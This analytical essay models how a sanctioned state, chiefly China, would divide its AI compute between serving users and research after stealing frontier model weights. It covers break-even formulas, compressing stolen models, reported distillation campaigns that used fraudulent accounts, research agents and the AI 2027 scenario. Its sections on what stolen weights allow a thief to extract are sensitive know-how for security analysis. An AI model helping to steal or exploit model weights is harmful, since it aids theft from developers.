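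If s, the share of working chips that serve users, is 0.5, research and training have the other half. If s is 0.8, they have only a fifth, and a theft could free no more than that. The November rules push s up because the chips most at risk are ones that companies rent for training. If China had 100 units of compute, with 65 serving users, and lost 10 units that had all been used for training, s would rise from 0.65 to 0.72 with no new users.

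## How much extra serving cancels the saving, and what split is best?

If about 65% of China's working chips already serve users, stealing a model can save compute only on the other 35%, while any growth in use adds to the 65%. A small increase in use would therefore cancel the saving.

To find out how little, set the compute stock to 1, so that net freed compute is f(1 − s) − s(m − 1). This is zero when:

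m = 1 + f(1 − s) ÷ s

This break-even point is an original calculation, not a published result, and all the uncertainty in f and s carries over to it. In the table, f is 0.03 for a state that keeps training the stolen model as heavily as Cursor trained Kimi, 0.12 for one that skips only its final training runs, and 0.5 for one that also drops more than 40% of its other research.

| Serving share before the theft (s) | Break-even m if f = 0.03 | Break-even m if f = 0.12 | Break-even m if f = 0.5 |
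|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.07 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 0.8 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.13 |

Suppose the state has 100 units of compute and s is 0.6, so 60 units go to serving and 40 to research and training. If theft saves 12% of the 40, it frees 4.8 units, which an 8% increase in serving would use up. If s is 0.3, the same 12% saving frees 8.4 units, and serving would have to grow by 28% to use them up. A state that already puts more of its compute into serving therefore saves less from theft, and each percentage point of growth in serving takes more compute.

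At the working value for China, the theft stops saving compute once serving grows by 2% to 27%, depending on f. ByteDance's reported token traffic grew by half in about two months in 2026 without any theft.

Beyond the break-even point, research can shrink quickly. Suppose serving takes 60% of the chip stock (s = 0.6) and the stolen model raises serving by half. Serving then takes 90% of the stock and leaves 10% for research instead of 40%. Even if the theft has made half of the original research unnecessary, the state still wants 20% of the stock for the rest and has only 10%.

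Serving cannot take more than the whole stock, so m cannot exceed 1 ÷ s, which is 1.67 when s is 0.6. If users of a stolen model want 3.8 times as much serving as before, most of them will have to wait or go without. In practice, m depends on how many requests the state decides to accept, and to decide that it needs some idea of the best split.

### The cheapest split for a developer that trains its own model

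Ege Erdil worked out a simple answer in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. He started from an estimate that OpenAI was using about as much compute each year to train a model as to run its models, though there is no obvious reason for the two to match. By Sam Altman's figures, OpenAI's models were generating about 36 trillion tokens a year. Developers at the time trained models on around 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one.

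Erdil's explanation is that developers can trade training compute for the compute used to run a model. They can train a model for longer so that it needs less computation per request, or let a weaker model work for longer on each request. Suppose that with ten times the training compute, a developer needs only a tenth of the running compute to give equally good answers. A developer using 1 unit for training and 100 for running could switch to 10 and 10, cutting total compute from 101 units to 20.

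The exchange rate need not be one for one. Erdil's general result is that if β orders of magnitude of training compute trade for α orders of magnitude of running compute, the cheapest split gives α ÷ (α + β) of the total to training. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.) The proof is short:

1. Call the training compute T and the running compute I. The developer wants T + I to be as small as possible without making the answers worse.
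2. If the developer shifts compute from training to running by some amount t, training falls to 10^(−βt) × T and running rises to 10^(αt) × I. The answers stay equally good.
3. At t = 0, the total cost changes at a rate proportional to αI − βT.
4. If the split is already the cheapest, a tiny shift in either direction can't lower the cost, so this rate must be zero and αI = βT.
5. Training's share of the total, T ÷ (T + I), is therefore α ÷ (α + β).

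If α = 2 and β = 1, a tenfold increase in training compute makes up for a hundredfold cut in running compute. A developer who splits 300 units evenly between training and running is wasting some, because it could get the same performance with about 283 by increasing training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cutting running compute by 0.2. Under the rule, it would use 200 units for training and 100 for running. From there, the same shift raises the total to 315 units, and the opposite shift raises it to 317.

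### What the exchange rate is

The estimates that Erdil used come from *Trading off compute in training and inference*, in which Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) separately studied several techniques, including training on more data, pruning (deleting the weights that matter least) and sampling many answers to keep the best. Their rule of thumb was that each technique can reduce either training or running compute by about one order of magnitude if the other increases by somewhat more than one. Where a computer can easily check answers, as with programs that have automatic tests, five or six orders of magnitude more running compute could save three or four orders of magnitude of training compute.

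These estimates date from the time of GPT-4, before developers trained models to reason at length. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) studied newer models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. He found that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more running compute.

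That figure doesn't quite match his own example. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with a tenth as much compute took 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that the others reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. But a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters, so it uses fewer operations per token. If the weaker models were about a third of the size, they would need only 0.7 orders of magnitude more compute to run.

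| Estimate | Running compute traded for one order of magnitude of training compute (α when β = 1) | Share for training under Erdil's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cutting training | 1 to 2 | 50% to 67% |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cutting running costs | 0.5 to 1 | 33% to 50% |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 1.4 | 58% |
| His example, counted in tokens | 1.2 | 54% |
| His example, if the weaker models are a third of the size | 0.7 | 40% |

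Ord's rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* is that one order of magnitude of running compute counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. This also gives about 1.4 orders of magnitude of running compute for each one of training. But he cites Villalobos and Atkinson for the rule, so it isn't independent support.

In every row, training gets between a third and two thirds of the total. Erdil's main point was that the best split is not very sensitive to the exchange rate. The rate would have to be about ten to one before one use of compute should get ten times as much as the other.

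AI companies' actual budgets seem consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving more to research in 2024. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on running its models in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40.

The fit is weaker than it looks because these figures count experiments as training, while Erdil's evidence is about the compute that goes into the model itself. If final runs took around a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, as they did in 2024, then serving took about ten times as much compute as the final runs, which is far from the split his rule gives. The rule fits better if experiments count as training, and there is a case for counting them because they make the final run more effective. But nobody has measured how much final-run compute a given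 amount of experimental compute can replace. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of this literature, found no common exponent and no balance that is best for every workload.

I would use the rule only to exclude extreme splits. China's estimated 35% for research and training is at the low end of the rule's range.

### What a theft changes

Erdil's developer uses its own compute to train its model. A thief starts with a model the victim has already trained, so the thief's only training decision is how much further training to do.

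Another Epoch AI analysis can help work out how much of this is worth doing. It treats a model's useful output as running compute multiplied by training compute raised to some power, which it estimates at about 1, with substantial uncertainty. If the power is exactly 1, output is T × I. A developer that has 100 units of compute and trains its own model then gets the most output, 2,500, by using 50 units for training and 50 for running the model. Erdil's rule gives the same split.

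Now suppose the state steals a model that took T₀ units to train and has B units of its own to use over the model's life. If it spends x on further training, its output is (B − x) × (T₀ + x). This is largest when:

x = (B − T₀) ÷ 2

If T₀ is larger than B, the best x is zero.

With B at 100 and a stolen model that took 40 units to train, the state should use 30 units for further training and 70 for serving, for an output of 4,900. If the stolen model took 200 units to train, the state should use all 100 for serving, for an output of 20,000. Using even 10 units for training would reduce that output to 18,900.

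The less compute a thief has, the more the theft therefore changes its best split. GPT-6 Astra's training run took roughly 630 million H100-equivalent hours. A single developer with 20,000 H100s has 175 million chip-hours a year, and by this formula should not train Astra any further. Corvino thinks China's AI workloads need at least 560,000 or so chips, which would supply 4.9 billion chip-hours a year. If China stole Astra and used all of those chips on it for a year, the best share for training would fall only from 50% to about 44%.

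The 44% is only a rough guide. It is calculated as if the whole country were one developer with one model, and as if a thief's further training were as effective per chip-hour as OpenAI's original run. The thief lacks OpenAI's data and training recipe, so the real figure for the stolen model should be lower. The formula also stops working when training and running compute are too far out of proportion, because eventually more of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

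Extra serving after a theft isn't necessarily a mistake, even past the break-even point. The break-even formula measures only what research loses. A better model also produces more with each chip-hour of serving, so the state has good reason to give serving more chip-hours.

### Spending compute once to make serving cheaper

Some further training is worth doing because it reduces the compute needed for serving. Suppose a stolen model takes 100 units of compute a month to serve, and the state can halve that by using 20 units once to compress it. This saves 50 units a month, so the state recovers the 20 units in 0.4 months, or 12 days. If the model has few users and takes only 2 units a month to serve, the same compression saves 1 unit a month. Recovering the 20 units then takes 20 months, by which time the model will probably be obsolete.

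A team at Nvidia has done this with gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI had published (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026, *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*). Much like a thief, the team had the weights but not OpenAI's training data.

The model consists of many layers, each with 128 "experts", groups of weights that handle different tokens. The team tested how much the output changed when they removed each expert, and which layers could work with only the most recent 8,192 tokens instead of the whole text. An optimisation program then chose the combination of changes that harmed the output least while reaching the required speed. It removed a quarter of the experts and applied the 8,192-token limit to 8 of the 18 layers that had used the whole text. To recover the lost quality, the team trained the smaller model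 on 84 billion tokens, using answers generated by the original, and then applied reinforcement learning.

On a machine with eight H100s, the new model produced tokens 1.22 times as fast as the original with short texts and 1.63 times as fast with long ones, and it was at least as accurate on average. The gain per request was smaller, at most 1.29 times, because it also depends on how many tokens the model uses to reach an answer. The team points out that a model that runs twice as fast saves nothing if its answers become twice as long.

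A gain of 1.29 cuts the serving load by about 22%. The example above assumed a cut of half, so its payback time would rise from 12 days to about 27, which is still very short.

The work in that example probably took far fewer than 20 units of compute. Gpt-oss-120B has 5.1 billion active parameters, so at six operations per parameter per token, processing the 84 billion tokens took roughly 2,000 H100-hours at 35% of top speed. This estimate leaves out the extra compute for long texts, generating the answers and reinforcement learning. Even if the true total was ten times higher, a service running on 1,000 H100s would save that much compute in about four days. Skilled engineers are more likely than chips to be the bottleneck.

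The state can't count on the bigger savings reported in older papers. Villalobos and Atkinson found that pruning could cut the compute needed to run a model tenfold, in exchange for about five times the training compute. But the method they examined repeatedly resets the remaining weights to their values from before training and retrains the model. A thief has neither those starting values nor the training data, and doesn't have enough compute to do this for a frontier model.

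The victim may already have made some of the possible savings in serving compute. A developer that expects heavy use can train a smaller model on more data, which takes more compute in training but less for each request. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted formulas to 106 small models to find the best size when users sample many answers to each question. The best models were much smaller than the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter would suggest, and were trained on far more data. None of the models tested had more than a billion parameters, so the exact sizes may not apply to frontier models. Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that developers are moving this way, since model sizes have been falling by about 40% a year relative to that rule. A thief gets a model sized for the victim's customers and chips, and may have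 less room to reduce the compute needed to serve it.

Compression strongly affects the break-even point. In the earlier case, serving rose from 60 units to 90 and left 10 for research. Compression that halved the compute needed for serving would cut it to 45 units and leave 55 for research. A 1.29-fold gain would cut it to 70 and leave 30, still less than the 40 the state had for research before the theft.

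### Serving now against capability later

A chip-hour spent on serving is useful immediately, while one spent on training is useful only once the new model is ready, but then improves every later hour of serving. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a planner makes this tradeoff by deciding how much compute to add to training in each period. The planner aims for the highest total of present and future consumption, with later consumption counting for less.

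The model assumes that a stock of AI chips loses about 30% of its value each year as chips fail and become outdated. This matters more to a sanctioned state than to most states. If it could get no new chips, its stock would do 70% as much work next year as this year, 49% the year after, and so on. All of that future work would add up to 2.3 years of serving at today's rate.

If such a state moves a tenth of this year's stock from serving to further training, it gives up a tenth of a year's serving and has to make that up over the remaining 2.3 years' worth. The training is therefore worthwhile if it makes later serving at least 4% more useful. If a newer model is likely to replace this one after another year, only 0.7 years' worth of serving remains, and the improvement has to be at least 14%. For a stolen model, 14% is probably closer, because frontier models become outdated quickly. Training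 that carries over to the state's next model has longer to make up for the lost serving.

Both figures give serving next year the same value as serving now. A government in a crisis may value serving now more, in which case it would demand a larger improvement.

### The last chip-hour in each use

Under the economic rule of equal marginal value, the state moves chip-hours to wherever the next one is worth most, until the last hour is worth the same in every use. If output is T × I, one more unit of training adds I and one more unit of serving adds T, so the two are equal when T = I, which is again Erdil's even split. With a stolen model that took 200 units to train and 100 units of serving, the first unit of further training adds 100 and another unit of serving adds 200, so the state should only serve.

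*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a version of the rule in a simplified mathematical model where a fixed budget is split between training examples and attempts at an answer. It also finds that as long as more training still makes each extra attempt more productive, training should get slightly more of the budget than the simple rule gives it.

The rule depends on the value of the last hour, which can be very different from the average. Suppose the first 10 units of serving go to an intelligence agency and are worth 50 points. The next 10 go to ministries and are worth 25, and the next 10 go to a public chatbot and are worth 8. If every 10 units of training are worth 15, the state should serve the agency and the ministries and use the rest for training, however long the queue for the chatbot is. A planner who looked only at the average would serve the chatbot too, because the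 30 units of serving are worth almost 28 points per 10.

A real government would struggle to quantify any of this. Serving has visible users and sometimes revenue, whereas nobody knows what an experiment is worth until it has finished. I suspect this biases the split towards serving.

### If the stock shrinks or the chips differ

These calculations assume that the theft doesn't change the size of the stock. Losing chips because of the theft would change the break-even point, though gaining chips that would have arrived anyway does not. If Washington responded by cutting off a share L of the stock, net freed compute would be f(1 − s) − s(m − 1) − L. With s at 0.65 and f at 0.12, the theft saves about 4% of the stock. Losing more than that would cancel the saving even if serving didn't grow, and over a third of China's stock is rented abroad.

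Existing chips can also do more work over time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 77% more agent work. China would probably gain less, because some of the improvement comes from new chips that it can't freely buy. Chinese developers may be able to copy the part that comes from better software.

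The calculations also assume that any chip can do either job. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between countries, makes the same assumption when it multiplies a nation's total computing power by a single fraction for training. For China this overstates what serving costs research, because many domestic chips are suited mainly to serving. If idle chips of this kind are equal to a share i of the working stock, the break-even point becomes:

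m = 1 + (i + f(1 − s)) ÷ s

With s at 0.6, f at 0.12 and i at 0.1, serving can grow by 25% before it takes any compute from research, instead of 8%. That case would have fit early 2025, when idle chips took on much of the work of running R1. By 2026, providers were rationing access, so i was probably close to zero.

Contracts can also separate serving chips from research chips. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may be unable to move that capacity to research. If a state gives a stolen model to several cloud companies, cutting back on serving may free chips that belong to a company with no research programme.

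### When nobody knows how much people will use it

Erdil assumed that developers know in advance how much people will use a model of a given quality, though he acknowledged that in practice they don't. Usage also depends on how good the model is. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, suppose that each customer has a minimum quality below which a model is useless to them, so a better model attracts more customers and each token sells for more. In their theory, the number of tokens a profit-seeking monopolist sells is proportional to the difference between the highest price anyone would pay for a token and the cost of generating it.

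The cost of training doesn't appear in that expression because it is the same however many tokens the company sells. So getting a stolen model for free wouldn't make a company serve it more, though getting a better model would.

Invented prices illustrate this effect on m. Suppose customers would pay up to 10 yuan for a batch of tokens from the old model and 16 for a batch from the stolen one, which takes twice as much compute to run. If compute is cheap and a batch costs 2 yuan to run on the old model and 4 on the stolen one, the margin rises from 8 yuan to 12. The company sells 50% more tokens, each taking twice the compute, so m is 3. If compute is scarce and a batch costs 6 yuan on the old model and 12 on the stolen one, the margin is 4 yuan on both, and the company sells no more tokens than before. Each token still takes twice the compute, so m is 2, well above any break-even point for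 a state that already serves heavily.

High chip prices would therefore limit serving in a sanctioned state, though perhaps not enough to leave any saving. They would not limit it if the government told companies to serve the model below cost.

Forecasts of demand are likely to be too low. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that worldwide demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A state that is unsure how popular a stolen model will be would do better to start with a low limit on serving and raise it later, because if it opens the model to everyone first, it can get the chips back only by cutting off users who have come to rely on it.

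## Can running the stolen model speed up research?

Besides serving a stolen model to users, the state could use it to help build a better model, which is called research inference. This use doesn't fit under either serving or training, because the chips run a finished model to help train a new one.

The break-even formula counts these chips as part of research, whether or not the state uses them well there. Judging that takes a separate test. Suppose the state uses a share g of its research and training compute to run the stolen model, and this makes the remaining compute p times as productive. Research then yields (1 − g) × p times as much as before, so the state gains if:

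p > 1 ÷ (1 − g)

Running the stolen model on 10% of research compute speeds up research if the other 90% becomes more than about 11% more productive. If the model takes a third of the compute, the rest must become more than 50% more productive. These shares include only the additional compute used to run the stolen model. Chinese developers already make training data with their own models, so if they switch that work to the stolen model, only the extra chip time it needs for the same job counts.

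### Making data and grading answers

*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects post by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day. A stronger model writes better step-by-step solutions and finds more of the errors in existing ones. Researchers generate many answers and keep only the best, so much of what the stronger model writes is never used to train the new one.

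In reinforcement learning, a stolen model can grade the new model's attempts at a problem, but the new model has to generate those attempts itself because it learns from its own successes and failures. Lambert says in Interconnects that generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so the state would still need most of that compute even with a stolen model.

A large grader can add a lot of compute. Suppose the new model has 50 billion active parameters and writes attempts of 10,000 tokens, while the stolen grader has 100 billion active parameters. The grader needs twice as much compute per token, but on DeepSeek's machines reading a token took only about a fifth as long as writing one. Reading an attempt would therefore take about 40% as much compute as writing it. If the grader also reasons for 5,000 tokens before giving a score, grading would take about 1.4 times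 as much compute in total as writing the attempt.

The state would do better to check programs with automatic tests where it can, and save the stolen model for grading work that a weaker grader would misjudge.

### What Chinese developers may already get from distillation

A developer can get some of this help without stealing weights, by distilling a model through an American company's service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against lists of criteria and write out the reasoning behind finished answers, while MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, focusing on programming and using software tools.

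OpenAI has made similar accusations. In a letter to Congress, it described Chinese developers combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning (quoted in Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). On 30 September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

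The accused companies have mostly not answered in public. CNN asked DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to comment on Anthropic's claims, but *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports no reply from any of them and notes that DeepSeek had yet to respond publicly to OpenAI. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Alibaba didn't respond to the state-run Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses the technique and that Anthropic wants to hold China back.

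In September, after American agencies named six Chinese firms, China's commerce ministry dismissed the distillation claims as groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the claims (reported by Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to do it.

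How much distillation matters to China is also in dispute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the American disclosures don't measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access would set some developers back only temporarily and hurt independent start-ups more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

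### How much compute does distillation spare?

CNAS argues that distillation has an advantage over theft because American chips generate the training data. The size of this advantage depends on the amount of data.

Nobody has published a token count for the campaigns against Claude. Lambert assumed in Interconnects that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives a total of 150 billion to 400 billion. CNAS uses his estimate and says that even a third of it would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for R1. A third is only about 8 to 21 times as much. Of the three companies, MiniMax accounted for most of the total. DeepSeek's 150,000 or so exchanges come to less than 4 billion tokens, and Lambert expected them to make a negligible difference to its V4 model. He thought the total across all three companies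 was enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully.

Generating that much text at home would take few chips. At 500 tokens a second per chip, the illustrative speed for a model with 100 billion active parameters, 1,000 chips would need about 4 to 9 days. That speed isn't especially optimistic, because DeepSeek's machines generated about 1,850 tokens a second per chip with a model of 37 billion active parameters, which is equivalent to nearly 700 with a model of 100 billion. The 128,000 H100-equivalents that Corvino thinks China uses for training could generate the text in under two hours.

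Training on the result also takes little compute. Putting 400 billion tokens through a model the size of V4-Pro takes just over 1% of the compute used to pre-train V4-Pro. Anthropic says that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips and cites this as a reason for export controls. On these numbers, though, a developer needs the chips much more for pre-training and reinforcement learning than for collecting Claude's answers and training on them.

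Filtering increases the computing time needed to produce good data. In his 2025 compute forecast, written to accompany the scenario AI 2027, Romeo Dean guesses that OpenAI had to generate about 16 tokens with one of its models for each one it kept. At that ratio, 400 billion tokens of filtered data would take 3.6 million chip-hours, or 1,000 chips running for five months. Dean also guesses that OpenAI generated 500 trillion tokens this way in 2024. At 500 tokens a second per chip, generating that many would occupy all 128,000 of China's training chips for three months.

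So American chips save Chinese developers little compute in campaigns of the size Anthropic has described. CNAS thinks the true volume is likely far larger than the companies have detected. That is plausible, but the volume would have to be about a thousand times larger to match Dean's guess about OpenAI.

### What the weights add

A state that has stolen a model's weights can learn things from the model that paying customers can't. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the original form of distillation, a new model learns to match all of a teacher model's probabilities, so it learns how likely the other options were as well as which token the teacher chose. Lambert explains in Interconnects that customers can't do this through an American company's service, because it doesn't give them the probabilities they would need. A state with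 the weights can run the model on its own chips and record every probability.

The state can also read the stolen model's reasoning. American companies often hide this reasoning from customers, and Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's from the outside. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, suggests that models with public weights may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. A stolen model would have the same advantage. For example, the state could retrain a copy as a grader and run it next to the chips that are training the new model. DeepSeek's researchers would have struggled to do that because they got their answers through scattered accounts.

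The new model could surpass the stolen one, since *Distillation Scaling Laws* reports that a student model, trained on a teacher model's outputs, can outperform its teacher. But Lambert warns that answers from a given teacher sometimes make the student worse for reasons researchers didn't expect, so the state would have to use compute to find out what works.

Distillation has one clear advantage over theft, because the teacher model keeps improving. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A stolen copy improves only if the thief improves it. The state could run the stolen model for grading and for work it wants to keep secret while its companies keep distilling newer American models.

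### Research agents and the experiments they need

An agent in a research programme might read the results of yesterday's trial runs, change the training code, start a new run and report to a human researcher. Assuming each agent writes 50 tokens a second, 30,000 agents produce 1.5 million tokens a second. At 500 tokens a second per chip, running them takes 3,000 chips.

This estimate leaves out what the agents read. If each agent has to process ten new tokens for every token it writes, and reading a token takes a fifth as much chip time as writing one, the requirement triples to 9,000 chips. Agents also spend time waiting for experiments to finish, which would lower the requirement.

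Both 3,000 and 9,000 chips are small shares of the 128,000 training chips. If 3,000 chips ran agents, the other 125,000 would have to become 2.4% more productive to make up for the loss, and if 9,000 did, the rest would have to become about 8% more productive. Thirty thousand AI agents programming around the clock seem likely to achieve gains of that size.

They may not manage much more, because their ideas need testing, and tests take chips. Computer engineers have a standard formula for this, called Amdahl's law. If a project spends a fraction w of its time waiting for experiments, and agents do everything else k times as fast, then:

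speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ k)

Suppose agents do the thinking and programming ten times as fast. A developer with plenty of chips, whose projects spend 40% of their time waiting, would finish them about 2.2 times as fast. A developer short of chips, whose projects spend 80% of their time waiting, would finish them only about 1.2 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but Chinese developers are probably closer to the second case, judging by Lin Junyang's account of experiments at Alibaba.

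Such a developer gains more from agents that choose experiments well than from agents that write code quickly. If the stolen model's advice let the second developer skip a quarter of its experiments without losing anything, the speed-up would rise from 1.2 to 1.6. Choosing experiments is harder than programming, though, and a model from another company wouldn't have the developer's past results until someone gave them to it.

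### A scenario of research with a stolen model

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a fictional account of how AI might develop. It includes a theft much like the one considered here, but it isn't evidence that such a theft would work. The authors presented it as one possible future, and said that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI but that their median dates were somewhat later.

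In the scenario AI 2027, an American company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-1, that speeds up its algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026. This means OpenBrain finds ways to get more out of the same compute 50% faster, making a week and a half's progress in a week. If China stole the weights, it could increase its own research speed by nearly 50%. China's leaders hesitate because they expect only one chance to steal a model, and a better one may come along. In February 2027 their spies steal Agent-2, which by then can triple OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

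China uses the stolen model, Agent-2, for research. The government has already brought the country's AI companies together under one of them, DeepCent, and by the time of the theft 40% of China's AI compute is at a single site. Six months later, DeepCent has trained Agent-2 further but is still progressing half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has fewer chips.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors give little support for the 50% figure. Their footnote to the claim discusses why companies might hide dangerous research abilities from the public, and doesn't derive the number. They seem to have applied OpenBrain's own speed-up to the thief. By Amdahl's law, a developer with fewer chips should gain less from the same agents.

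Their assumption about China's chips has held up better. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate China's stock in mid-2026 at 3 million H100-equivalents, close to Zakaria's 2.8 million. But China's AI companies have not merged their programmes as they do in the story.

Another footnote in AI 2027 describes how a sanctioned state could use a stolen model to get more computing out of the chips it already has. In the scenario, DeepCent's chips are of many makes, hard to connect, and slowed by immature software. AI 2027 presents fixing this as mostly a matter of effort and testing, so DeepCent assigns the work to the stolen Agent-2, and within about a month its chips are working almost as efficiently as American ones.

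Even part of that gain would be valuable. If agents got 128,000 chips running at 30% of top speed instead of 25%, that would be equivalent to adding 25,600 chips, more than the roughly 15,000 that China would free by cancelling its final training runs. This is good work for agents because engineers can measure at once whether a change makes a program run faster. But a month still seems very optimistic after DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips. Better software also can't give a network more bandwidth than it was built with.

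### How the scenario divides compute

Dean's forecast covers how the leading American company would divide its compute as AI takes over research. He describes this part as "a best guess not an informed forecast".

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% |
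| Serving outside users | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring the models | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In the forecast, the company withholds its best models from the public in 2027 because they are so useful for research, and the share of its compute that serves outside users falls by more than half. Most of the growth goes to experiments. Dean keeps agents at 6% of compute because running more of them would produce more ideas than the remaining compute could test.

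By late 2027, experiments get nearly six times as much compute as agents do. A state that kept to this ratio and ran agents on 3,000 chips would need another 17,500 for the agents' experiments, or about 14% of China's training chips.

Dean's starting point is doubtful, however. He gives experiments 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and training runs 40%, which is about 60% of the compute not used for serving or monitoring. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took less than 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute that year. Dean may be counting training runs that never led to a released model, which would explain some of the difference. If Epoch AI's estimate is closer, experiments already took a large share before agents arrived, and the real shift would be much smaller than the table shows.

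The story also allows for diminishing returns. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times, but its algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. The authors think about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute, so they estimate that this roughly doubles overall progress.

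### What happened in 2026

The scenario's early dates can now be compared with what companies report. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. These ratings call for some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make them. The company found no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development.

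Amdahl's law suggests why so much automation could have so modest an effect. If the 26% were a share of the time that research takes, and Claude did that part instantly, the whole would go only 35% faster. (Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, which would add something.)

The finding is consistent with the 50% speed-up that AI 2027 gives for early 2026, since 50% is less than a doubling. But in the story Agent-1 doubles OpenBrain's pace by January 2027, and Anthropic had not seen a lasting change of that size by September. Anthropic also has far more compute for experiments than a Chinese developer does. If Anthropic's researchers haven't doubled their pace with Claude, a Chinese developer that stole Claude probably wouldn't double its pace.

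A Chinese developer that stole a model would also be replacing agents it already has. According to CNAS, MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training. The claim to be first is doubtful, because American companies were already using their models in research, but it does show that Chinese developers are working this way. If a developer's own agents already make its research 20% faster and the stolen model would make it 35% faster, the theft adds only 12.5% to its current speed. By the earlier test, a gain of that size would justify moving up to 11% of the research compute to the stolen model.

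The state would have trouble measuring how much the stolen model speeds up its research. CNAS explains that measuring what distillation contributes would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. A state with stolen weights could try a cheaper comparison, giving the stolen model to some research teams and the best domestic model to others, with the same number of chips for each team. After a few months it would have a rough idea of which teams had learned more, but the best researchers would probably have joined the teams with the stolen model, which would bias the result.

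## Who would decide the split, and how would it differ between states?

China has no single planner in charge of all its chips, although the formula for net freed compute assumes that a state does. Internet companies, telecom carriers, local governments and the armed forces all have their own chips, and start-ups rent much of what they use. A company that wants customers would divide the same chips differently from a ministry that wants a secret research tool.

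### Who holds China's chips

Public data don't show how many chips each kind of owner has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives separate figures for the large American cloud companies but puts all mainland Chinese buyers into one category. That category includes any chips the military has bought, if Epoch AI has counted them.

The big internet companies have influence beyond their own data centres. WireScreen (2026), which traces company ownership, found that Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups it calls the "AI tigers", and Alibaba in three. Alibaba is also the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax, with 12.6%. A start-up that rents chips from one of these companies may therefore be renting from a shareholder that also competes with it. If that company needed more chips to serve a stolen model, an obvious option would be to take them from the training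 runs of the start-ups renting from it.

Fewer companies control the rental market for domestic chips. Baidu and Huawei have over 70% of the market for cloud services built on Chinese-designed chips, according to a Frost & Sullivan report cited by Tom's Hardware. A stolen model would be safest on chips like these, and Beijing could arrange a good deal of serving capacity by talking to just those two companies.

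Local governments are also adding to the stock. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, led by technology firms and state-owned enterprises.

### What Beijing can make them do

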